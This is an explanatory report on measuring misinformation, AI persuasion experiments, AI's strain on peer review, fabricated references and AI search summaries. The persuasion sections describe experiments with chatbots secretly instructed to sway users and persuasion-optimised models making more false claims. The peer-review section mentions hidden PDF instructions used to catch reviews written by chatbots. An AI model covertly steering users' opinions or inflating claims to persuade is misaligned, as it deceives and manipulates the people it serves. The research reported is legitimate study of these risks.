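Nobody has a count of false beliefs, so people who want to know how misinformed the public is often count something easier. They may count the false items produced, the items people saw, the claims people believed or the claims people acted on. These four quantities can change independently. A propagandist who posts a thousand fake videos that nobody watches has increased only production. If ten million people watch a single false video, perhaps few of them will believe it, and fewer still will act on it.

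### How much false content people see

The best-known low estimate comes from a 2020 paper in *Science Advances* by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts, David Rothschild and two colleagues. They combined records of what Americans watched on television and read on computers and phones between 2016 and 2018. Fake news made up 0.15% of the average American's media consumption, or about one minute in every eleven hours. News of any kind made up at most 14%, so about 1% of the news people consumed was fake.

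Allen and colleagues identified fake news from lists of unreliable websites. This method lets researchers classify billions of page views, but it counts all stories on listed sites as fake and all others as sound. The *Chicago Tribune* headline that put so many people off vaccination would have counted as sound. The estimate also predates generative AI.

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), the newest large measurement, looks far worse. It puts the share of misinformation at about 25% on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn. Fact-checkers and researchers collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, then drew 500 per platform in each country and judged them one by one. A post's chance of being drawn was proportional to its views, so the shares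 reflect what people saw rather than just what was posted.

However, these figures are shares of posts on five subjects where false claims are common: health, climate change, migration, national politics and the war in Ukraine. The team found the posts by searching for about 100 keywords in each language. Half the keywords were neutral, such as "migrants", and half were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". If a tenth of somebody's TikTok viewing concerned these subjects (an invented figure), such misinformation would make up about 2.5% of all their TikTok viewing. That is still much more than 0.15%, but Allen and colleagues measured misinformation as a share of all media use, including television drama, and counted only listed sites, so both estimates could be right.

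Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) put the shares in spring 2025 at about 20% on TikTok and 8.5% on YouTube. The shares on the other platforms have hardly changed. Two measurements are too few to establish a trend, especially when the choice of keywords can affect the result.

A random sample of everything users saw would be better, and only the platforms can supply one. Science Feedback asked all six for a random sample of posts under the EU's Digital Services Act. Only LinkedIn, the platform with the least misinformation, provided one. TikTok and YouTube let Science Feedback query their data. For the other three, Science Feedback relied on search functions and outside tools. Some of the differences between platforms may therefore come from how it collected the posts.

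### How much of it AI made

In the October 2025 sample, AI generated about 24% of the misinformation on TikTok and 19% on YouTube. AI-made misinformation was therefore roughly 6% of what people saw about these subjects on TikTok and 2% on YouTube, based on each platform's overall share of misinformation. It included videos of invented doctors giving health advice. Across all the platforms, only 16.5% of AI-made misinformation carried a visible label.

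The earlier measurement did not record which items were AI-made, so we can't tell whether AI added to the total or replaced falsehoods people would otherwise have made by hand. If a seller of fake cures used to hire an actor and now generates one with AI, the share of misinformation that is AI-made rises, but viewers are no worse off.

Fact-checkers' collections show what AI misinformation looks like, but are a poor guide to how much of it there is. For *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 AI-made or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026, which people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times. They judged 94 (84%) substantially misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. They thought 46 (41%) could contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health,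 and the other 66 had little or no potential to do so.

These percentages describe the collection, which Full Fact calls a snapshot. A snapshot cannot support the report's opening statement that more people in Britain see AI-made misinformation than ever before, although that is probably true. The harm ratings are judgements about what an item could do, and nobody measured its actual effect.

Counting everything AI produces would be even worse, because much of it is accurate. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of American news articles, but that figure doesn't measure how many of those articles were wrong.

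### What surveys of belief get wrong

Researchers usually find out what people believe by asking them, and some of the answers are guesses. Suppose that 10% of people believe a false claim, 40% know it is false and 50% have never thought about it. If the last group guesses evenly between "true" and "false", 35% of the public will appear to be misinformed. Offering "don't know" as an answer helps, but some people prefer to guess.

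Other people give the answer that favours their side, which researchers call partisan cheering. In 2017 the political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which showed more people. About 15% of Trump voters chose the visibly emptier picture, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. It is hard to believe that they all misread it. John Bullock and colleagues found in 2015 that small payments for correct answers removed more than half of the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. Payment doesn't fully solve the problem, because people may give whatever answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct.

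Researchers warn that AI can rig opinion polls, according to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*. A rigged poll could show a change in public belief even if no one had changed their mind.

### Persuasion by conversation

Randomised experiments avoid some of these problems. They compare people who talk to a persuasive chatbot with people who don't. Guessing and cheering should affect both groups about equally, so they mostly cancel out.

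*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, then rated their agreement again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Treatment conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

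The average persuasive setup moved people by 9.4 points relative to a control group. The strongest unmodified model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved them by 11.8. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after people talked to it, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, but training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which replies would change minds, generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, level with the older GPT-4o, so a propagandist would not need the largest models.

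Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies tested. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

Many of those claims were false. The researchers checked 466,769 of them, mostly with another language model whose ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings, and found 81% accurate. But when they told the March 2025 GPT-4o to persuade people using information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 if they initially disagreed. With those settings, chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. That means about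 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making more claims, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The most persuasive settings also produced about 15.5 accurate claims per conversation, compared with 4.7 on average. The lower accuracy rate therefore does not by itself show that people came away worse informed, because that depends on which claims they remembered.

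Hause Lin and colleagues published a related set of experiments in *Nature* in December 2025. They tested persuasion about candidates as well as policies, and voters usually have firmer views about candidates. In the main study, 2,306 Americans each talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages moved support by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the average effect of recent campaign advertisements.

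A person who moves from 10 to 14 on this scale still votes for Trump, so a shift of 3.9 points doesn't mean that 3.9% of Trump voters switched sides. The team ran similar experiments before national elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs produced shifts of ten points or more. The researchers told the chatbots to stick to facts, but some claims were false, and chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

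### The 2026 experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against people, including world-champion debaters. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The AI also beat professional charity canvassers.

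The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the AI was made to write at a human pace and length, debaters who had practised against it were just as persuasive. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were accurate. People's sense that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false (a correlation of 0.05).

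The team contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the effect of one conversation with the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These studies measured opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions by asking British participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But how much a version of the AI changed opinions was essentially uncorrelated with how many signatures it produced. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, though it still increased them. Chatbots mostly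 changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

This is a problem for anyone who estimates harm from changes in belief, or from changes in intentions, as the Facebook vaccine study did. AI could increase harmful actions by getting existing believers to act, without creating new ones. Signing a petition takes very little effort, though, and it is unclear whether the same would hold for refusing a vaccine or joining a riot.

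### Why a paid experiment can mislead

In these experiments, researchers paid people to talk about politics with a chatbot. Outside experiments, a persuader first has to get people to listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it. The researchers found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. After allowing for the cost of reaching people, they estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But a campaign can buy more advertising slots far more easily than it can find more voters who want to talk to its chatbot.

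Paid experiments could also understate the danger, because participants talk only once to an unfamiliar chatbot. An assistant that people use every day may have a lot of information about them, have their trust and have many chances to repeat an argument.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both possibilities. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Some of the others used the normal assistant for those eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

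The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, this amounts to a shift in support of about one percentage point from the hidden persuasion and 21 from the open conversation.

Few people heard much of the hidden argument. The assistant raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open argument. Even among people who heard the argument because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

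Repeating the argument did not seem to make it more persuasive. The weekly surveys showed no growing effect, and participants whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often, but their views shifted no more than other participants' did. The effect looked larger among people who trusted the assistant (0.060 compared with 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants whose assistant had the hidden instructions were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it.

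The experiment doesn't rule out stronger covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade, as the British researchers did. Four weeks is a short time to build trust, and participants knew they were in a study. A company could also wait for users to raise a subject, when a long answer would seem natural. Users seldom raise elections, which accounted for about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude in late September 2026. About 5.75% concerned politics, public policy or social issues more broadly.

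### From one conversation to a population

We can estimate a population's shift by multiplying reach by effect, as the Facebook vaccine study did. Suppose a country is voting on the basic income proposal. Half of its voters use a particular chatbot, and 5% of those users, or 2.5% of all voters, have a long conversation in which it argues for one side of the proposal. I invented these reach figures. The effects come from the American experiment, but I assume that 40% of the open conversation's effect remains after a month, as in the 2025 British study.

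| Scenario | Voters reached | Effect on those reached | Shift among all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the open conversation on the eve of the vote | 100% | 21 points | 21 points |
| 2.5% have it on the eve of the vote | 2.5% | 21 points | 0.5 points |
| 2.5% have it a month earlier | 2.5% | 8.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Half use an assistant with hidden instructions | 50% | 1 point | 0.5 points |

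The first row applies the experiment's result directly to a country. Assuming a more plausible reach cuts the shift by a factor of 40, and also assuming a month's delay cuts it to about a hundredth of the original. The chatbot would have to have the conversation with about 12% of all voters a month before the vote to move the result by one point.

The last row is more worrying than its small effect suggests. The one-point estimate is an average across everyone who uses the assistant, including those who never heard the argument. A company that controlled a popular assistant might therefore gain as much from giving it hidden instructions as from open persuasion just before the vote. But the estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7 points), and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

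The figures in all four rows are probably too high for a real campaign. In the experiment, the chatbot argued against each person's view, while a company pushing one side would spend much of its effort on voters who already agreed. Rival chatbots might also push the other way. Still, a shift of half a point could decide a very close vote.

### What this means for the first view

Persuasive conversations with AI can change people's minds, but people seldom have them, and most of the effect fades. This is evidence against AI propaganda soon converting whole populations to false beliefs. In the simple model from the section on error correction, if AI led an extra 0.5% of non-believers to adopt a false belief each year, *m* would rise from 0.02 to 0.025 and the long-run share of believers would rise from 10% to about 12%. If AI instead halved the correction rate, the share would rise to 18%.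 Nobody has shown that AI has either effect.

Most of the experiments also measured opinions about policies and candidates. Being persuaded to support basic income doesn't make someone misinformed, so the evidence about false beliefs is indirect, mainly that chatbots made false claims and participants failed to notice them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite separate research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories, and other research in which it talked people out of them.

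The view is stronger for chatbots that people choose to consult, which may give long, fluent answers full of claims that are hard to check. If users cannot spot the false ones, accuracy depends on the companies that build the chatbots and on whoever checks their work. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and looking for changes in its answers. That would be a form of error correction, so here the first view relies on the second.

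Averages can also hide rare but serious effects. Yang and colleagues include radicalisation and incitement to crime among the possible misuses of persuasive AI. If a chatbot pushed one user in 100,000 towards violence, an experiment with 3,160 people would almost certainly miss the effect, but among 50 million users it would affect 500 people.

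## Science and peer review under growing volumes of machine-written work

Chatbots draw heavily on published research when they answer questions about health or the climate, so their accuracy depends partly on how well scientists catch one another's mistakes. Before publication, an editor sends a paper to a few experts, who may ask for changes or recommend rejecting it. Later, other researchers may repeat the work and get a different result. If a published paper proves fraudulent or badly wrong, the journal can retract it, publicly telling readers not to rely on it.

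Peer review, replication and retraction all take the time of people who understand the subject. Reviewers usually work unpaid, in between their own research. A replication can take months, and psychologists seldom published one even before AI. To retract a paper, an editor has to investigate and often argue with the authors. Putting another paper online takes very little effort, so expert attention is the scarce resource. AI could make it scarcer, because a language model can draft a paper in minutes while a careful reading still takes hours.

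### The queue for reviewers

Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a month and its reviewers have 1,000 hours a month to review them, or ten hours per paper. Submissions grow by 20% a year and reviewers' time by 5%. (All these numbers are invented.) After three years, the journal receives 173 papers a month and has 1,158 hours of reviewing time. It can either keep giving each paper ten hours, which covers 116 papers a month and leaves the rest to pile up, or review them all at 6.7 hours each.

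Spending less time on each paper means missing more errors. Suppose every paper contains one serious error, and each hour of reading has a one-in-ten chance of revealing it. Ten hours of reading per paper would then reveal 65% of the errors, while 6.7 hours would reveal 51%.

| | At the start | Third year, ten hours per paper | Third year, no backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers received per month | 100 | 173 | 173 |
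| Papers reviewed per month | 100 | 116 | 173 |
| Wait by the end of the year | None | 11 months | None |
| Errors reviewers miss per month | 35 | 40 | 85 |

Journals can keep most of the extra errors out by letting papers wait longer for review, but this delays good papers too. Editors can also reject papers without sending them to reviewers, which saves time but means some good papers never get a proper reading. Conferences have less room to delay because they have to choose papers before they meet.

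The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is under this kind of pressure. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report that its submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, an average of 56% a year. It had 17,886 reviewers in 2026, so if each paper got three reviews, the average reviewer wrote about four. ICML gets many of its reviewers by requiring qualified authors to review other people's papers, so its supply of reviewers grows with submissions, unlike in the example. However, people who have to review may take less care than volunteers.

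Some of the growth would have happened without AI writing tools, because machine learning is a booming field. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, analysed submissions to another large conference, the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It judged 61% of them to be mostly human-written and only 9% to be more than half AI-written.

Kusumegi and colleagues tried to measure AI's effect on researchers' output in a paper in *Science* in December 2025. They used preprints, papers posted online before peer review, and dated each researcher's adoption of AI to the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) shows that this dating rule can produce a rise by itself. Researchers are less likely to be flagged in months when they post little, so the months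 before a first flag tend to have low output. Output therefore seems to rise afterwards even if nothing has changed. The same rise appeared in a simulation in which AI had no effect, and in real data from before ChatGPT existed. AI may well have increased output, but this method can't show by how much.

### Reviews written by AI

Reviewers have started using AI too. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (Shen and Wang, 2026) trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and ran it on about 2,000 ICLR reviews from each later year. The detector classed almost none as AI-generated in 2022 and 2023, 7% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. At the journal *Nature Communications*, the share rose from under 2% in 2024 to 12% in 2025. Pangram ran a different detector on all the ICLR 2026 reviews and classed 21% of them, or 15,899, as fully AI-generated.

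Both detectors flagged almost nothing written in 2022, so they rarely mistake ordinary human writing for AI. But they may not be able to tell a review that AI wrote from one that a person wrote and AI polished. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which this mistake was frequent. Detectors also can't show whether the reviewer read the paper.

One reason to worry about AI reviews is that their errors can be correlated. If three reviewers each have a 50% chance of missing a flaw and err independently, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time. If they all rely on a chatbot that misses it 30% of the time, all three will miss it 30% of the time. This should be rare for now, because at the rate Pangram found, fewer than 1% of papers would get three fully AI-generated reviews if reviewers decided independently whether to use AI.

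Conferences have adopted very different rules for AI in peer review. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), ICLR 2026 let reviewers use AI to write reviews, NeurIPS 2025 banned it for the core work of reviewing, and AAAI 2026 added an official AI review to the human ones. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that ICLR also warned reviewers that their own papers might be rejected if they submitted false claims or invented references.

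ICML banned reviewers from using AI in 2025 and tried two rules in 2026. One banned it entirely, and the other let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. The organisers also hid instructions in the PDFs to detect reviews by people who had fed the file to a chatbot. They flagged about 1% of all reviews, written by people who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers as a result.

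ICML randomly assigned one of two rules to some papers and reviewers, so Kim and colleagues could test whether the choice of rule mattered. Acceptance rates under the two rules were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the looser rule were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the researchers who supervised the process rated them slightly higher.

This is reassuring about the rule but is weaker evidence about AI, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule reported at least one forbidden use. Pangram's detector classed only 52% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37% under the looser rule. The experiment therefore compared two groups that both used AI a lot, one somewhat more than the other. A steady acceptance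 rate also doesn't show that reviewers accepted the right papers.

Peer reviewers may not have been very good at finding flaws before AI. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had planted. In another experiment, at NeurIPS in 2021, whether a paper was accepted depended a good deal on which reviewers it got. If reviewers usually miss the kind of flaw planted in the first experiment, AI can't make them much worse at finding it.

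### References to papers that do not exist

Most errors in papers are hard to count because someone has to understand the work to find them. Invented references are easier to count because anyone can check whether the cited paper exists. Language models sometimes hallucinate, which means they produce plausible but false information, including invented references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the problem with references persists.

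Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues built an automated system to check the references in 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the work. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

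These figures are probably far too low. Topaz's group checked only the 77% of references that carried an identifying number from PubMed, a large index of medical papers (HealthDay, 2026). An invented paper has no such number, so the system could catch a fake only if it carried another paper's number. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers estimated how many of the flagged references were fake, but not how many fakes they had missed. They also couldn't determine the cause, which might be careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct or organised fraud.

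Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from four collections of papers against databases. Misprints and obscure sources always leave some references unmatched, and the unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers treated the increase since then as hallucinated. By August 2025 it amounted to 0.27% of references in a sample of biomedical journal papers, 0.39% on the preprint site arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint site for the social sciences, law and the humanities. They estimated 146,932 hallucinated references across the four collections in 2025.

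For biomedical journals, Zhao's estimate is about one reference in 370, while Topaz's results for 2025 imply roughly one in 12,500. The references that Topaz's group left out probably account for much of the gap, though Zhao's method would also count references that had recently become harder to match for other reasons. Both groups found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024.

Most of the affected papers contain a few fake references among many real ones. This suggests that the problem comes more from ordinary researchers accepting an AI's suggestions without checking them all than from a few people mass-producing junk. Fake references are most common in papers by small teams and by authors with few earlier publications. But AI had left traces in an estimated 89% of biomedical papers by the end of 2025, so most researchers who use it seem to avoid fake references, or at least to avoid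 detection.

A fake reference shows that nobody looked up the source, though it doesn't make the paper's results wrong. Zhao and colleagues suspect that authors more often cite a real paper for something it doesn't say, which is harder to notice.

arXiv has publicised sanctions over hallucinated references, as Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, note. Journals have mostly relied on policies about AI use, but Zhao and colleagues cite work by He and Bu which concludes that these have failed to curb the surge in AI-assisted writing. Topaz's group wants publishers to check every reference in every manuscript, which software could largely do.

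### Fraud before AI

Organised fraud can do more harm than a careless reference because the results may be invented. *Paper mills* are businesses that sell fabricated or very poor papers to researchers who need publications for their careers. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) compiled expert lists of 32,786 suspected paper-mill articles. They found that the number of these articles was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted articles and every 15 years for all publications.

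These lists contain only articles that somebody has noticed, so some of the growth may come from people looking harder. Richardson and colleagues accept that large-scale fraud might always have existed undetected, and they think most paper-mill products are still undiscovered.

Some of this fraud gets past peer review with the help of editors. *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each paper, so the researchers could look for editors who had handled an unusually high share of papers that were later retracted or publicly criticized. They flagged 45 people, 0.25% of the journal's editors, who had handled 1.3% of its articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted. Recruiting more reviewers would not solve this, because a corrupt editor can choose the reviewers or ignore them.

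Punishing journals has not worked very well either. An organisation called ARDA advertises publication in a list of journals that grew from 14 titles in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When the index Scopus removed some of these journals, ARDA dropped them from its list and added new ones.

Very little of this fraud depended on AI. Richardson and colleagues examined 2,213 articles that shared duplicated images, a sign that the experiments did not happen as described. About 98% of them appeared before 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. AI could still help paper mills. A forger who can generate a new image for every paper does not need to reuse old ones, so investigators would lose one of their best clues.

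### An invented disease

Researchers were able to trace one error from institution to institution because they had planted it themselves. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her colleagues invented *bixonimania*, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They published two blog posts and two fake preprints about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the preprints stated that the entire paper was made up.

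In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called the made-up disease bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said too much blue light caused it. Some of the questions put to the chatbots already named the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström gave only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then reached bixonimania after ruling them out, she said in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She attributes this to training data collected from the web. But the first answers came within weeks of the hoax, and training usually takes months, so the chatbots may have found it through live web searches.

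In November 2024, bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes, described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition. Osmanovic Thunström said that chatbots then treated the disease as better established because a peer-reviewed paper had referred to it.

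*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), lists three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, as the reason and states that the authors disagree with the retraction. The preprint site withdrew one of the hoaxes, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), on 10 April, after it had been online for 23 months. *Nature* had reported the experiment three days earlier, so publicity probably did more than routine checking to prompt these corrections.

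Nobody has shown that the *Cureus* paper mentioned the hoax because of the chatbots. An ordinary search could also have turned up the preprint. The paper mentioned it in a single sentence, which had no bearing on its findings about patients. Other reviewers may have stopped the hoax elsewhere, as Osmanovic Thunström hopes, but nobody would hear about a sentence that a reviewer had deleted.

Anyone who read the preprint would have recognized the hoax, yet the error got past the preprint site, the authors, the reviewers and the editor. Each may have assumed that someone else had read it. The chatbots then treated the journal's mistake as confirmation, although it came from the same hoax as their own claims.

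### More errors, or fewer caught?

Errors in the published record can increase because authors make more or because reviewers and editors catch a smaller share. In the queue example, the errors that reviewers missed rose from 35 to 85 a month when the journal cleared its backlog. If the journal had had enough reviewers to give all 173 papers ten hours each, they would still have missed 60. About half of the increase therefore came from the extra papers and half from the weaker scrutiny.

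Real data clearly show more errors entering. Fabricated references have multiplied, and suspected paper-mill articles are growing much faster than science as a whole.

It is less clear whether reviewers and editors are catching a smaller share of fake references than they used to. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references get past arXiv's moderators. They also traced 2,241 biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. These are poor results, but there is no earlier figure to compare them with. arXiv's moderators do not systematically check reference lists. Reviewers probably seldom did so before AI, when fake references were rare, so this safeguard may always have been weak.

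The evidence of decline is stronger for correction after publication. If suspected paper-mill articles double every 1.5 years and retractions every 3.3 years, the number of suspected articles per retraction doubles about every 2.75 years. Most of the articles with duplicated images were several years old, but journals had retracted only 34.1% of them. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in which Topaz's group found fabricated references, though many of those papers were recent and some publishers may not have known about the references.

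In all these cases, somebody had already detected the problem. Detection has improved a great deal, and the number of articles that draw comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report suspected problems, has been doubling every 3.6 years. Journals are falling behind at the next stage, where an editor has to investigate and publicly reject the article's claim, and better detection can add to their backlog.

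AI also adds to the supply of good research. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) surveys its achievements, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures, which used to take slow laboratory work to determine. A faster supply of sound papers is a benefit, but reviewers have to read those too, and can't tell which papers are sound until they have read them. Jimenez and colleagues argue that AI could also expand science's capacity to check results, if institutions change to make use of it. AAAI's trial gives some support to this idea, since the organisers generated all their AI reviews in less than a day (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026).

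Fake references should be among the easiest errors for software to catch, but the databases it relies on are becoming less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of non-existent papers because other papers have cited them. An author who looks up one of them may find the entry and take it as proof that the paper exists.

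## AI answer engines and the funding of journalism

Reporters also find and correct errors, but most need to be paid to do it. Advertisers pay publishers for visits to their websites, and many subscribers first arrive as casual visitors. Search engines have long sent publishers many of those visitors. An *answer engine* is a search tool or chatbot that replies with a written answer instead of a list of links. Readers who are content with the answer have no reason to visit the site whose reporting it summarises, so that site earns nothing from them.

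Fewer clicks could therefore lead to fewer visits, less revenue, fewer reporters and eventually more errors that nobody exposes. The evidence is strong for the first step and gets weaker with each later one.

### What lost clicks could cost

Suppose a news site gets 10 million visits a month, 40% of them from search. If search visits fall by 40%, the site loses 1.6 million visits a month, or 16% of its total. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) puts typical advertising revenue at about $9 to $31 per 1,000 page views. If each visit is to one page, the site loses about $14,000 to $50,000 a month. If a reporter costs $7,000 a month, a figure invented for this example, that would pay for two to seven reporters.

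The loss depends heavily on how much a site relies on search. A site that got 15% of its visits from search would lose only 6% of its total visits. A publisher could also make its cuts outside the newsroom.

On the other hand, a newsroom can lose money even when the lost visits are not to news stories. Few people search for an account of last night's council meeting. A paper may pay the reporter who covered it with money from visits by people looking up bin collections or match times, which answer engines handle well. Nobody is worse informed for getting a kick-off time from Google, but the paper has less money to report on the council.

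### The AI Overviews experiment

In May 2024 Google began showing American users AI Overviews, machine-written summaries that usually sit above the ordinary search results. Early estimates of the damage to other websites varied widely. PPC Land, an online advertising trade publication, lists several, including a 34.5% loss of clicks for top-ranked pages and a 61% fall in the click rate on unpaid results. These studies compared different periods or different searches, so other changes at Google or in people's habits could have caused part of the fall. Google disputed some of the studies, and one of its executives said "from our point of view the web is thriving".

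Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, settled much of this argument with a randomised experiment. In January 2026 they recruited Americans who used Google and Chrome on desktop computers, and had them install a browser extension. Of the 1,065 participants, 396 saw Google's normal results. For another 374, the extension removed each AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The remaining 295 got AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. The extension recorded what people did for two weeks. Over 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure whether anything had changed.

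Agarwal and Sen revised their results in June, and PPC Land reports the new figures. Google produced an Overview for about 41% of searches. On those searches, Overviews cut clicks to outside websites by 39.8%, from 0.62 per search when the extension hid the Overview to 0.37 when people saw it. They also raised the share of searches that ended without a visit to an outside site from 54% to 73%. When Google had no Overview to show, the two groups behaved alike, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference. People didn't make up for the lost clicks by searching more often.

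Almost all of the loss came from Overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. Most of it came from searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. The estimates for people looking for a particular site or trying to buy something were too noisy to show an effect. Google chose where to put each Overview, so the position may partly reflect the kind of question people asked.

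The experiment found no change in clicks on the adverts that Google sells on its own results pages, so Google seems to have kept this income while other sites lost visitors. But the April draft reports only about 0.02 advert clicks per search among people who saw an Overview, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest change.

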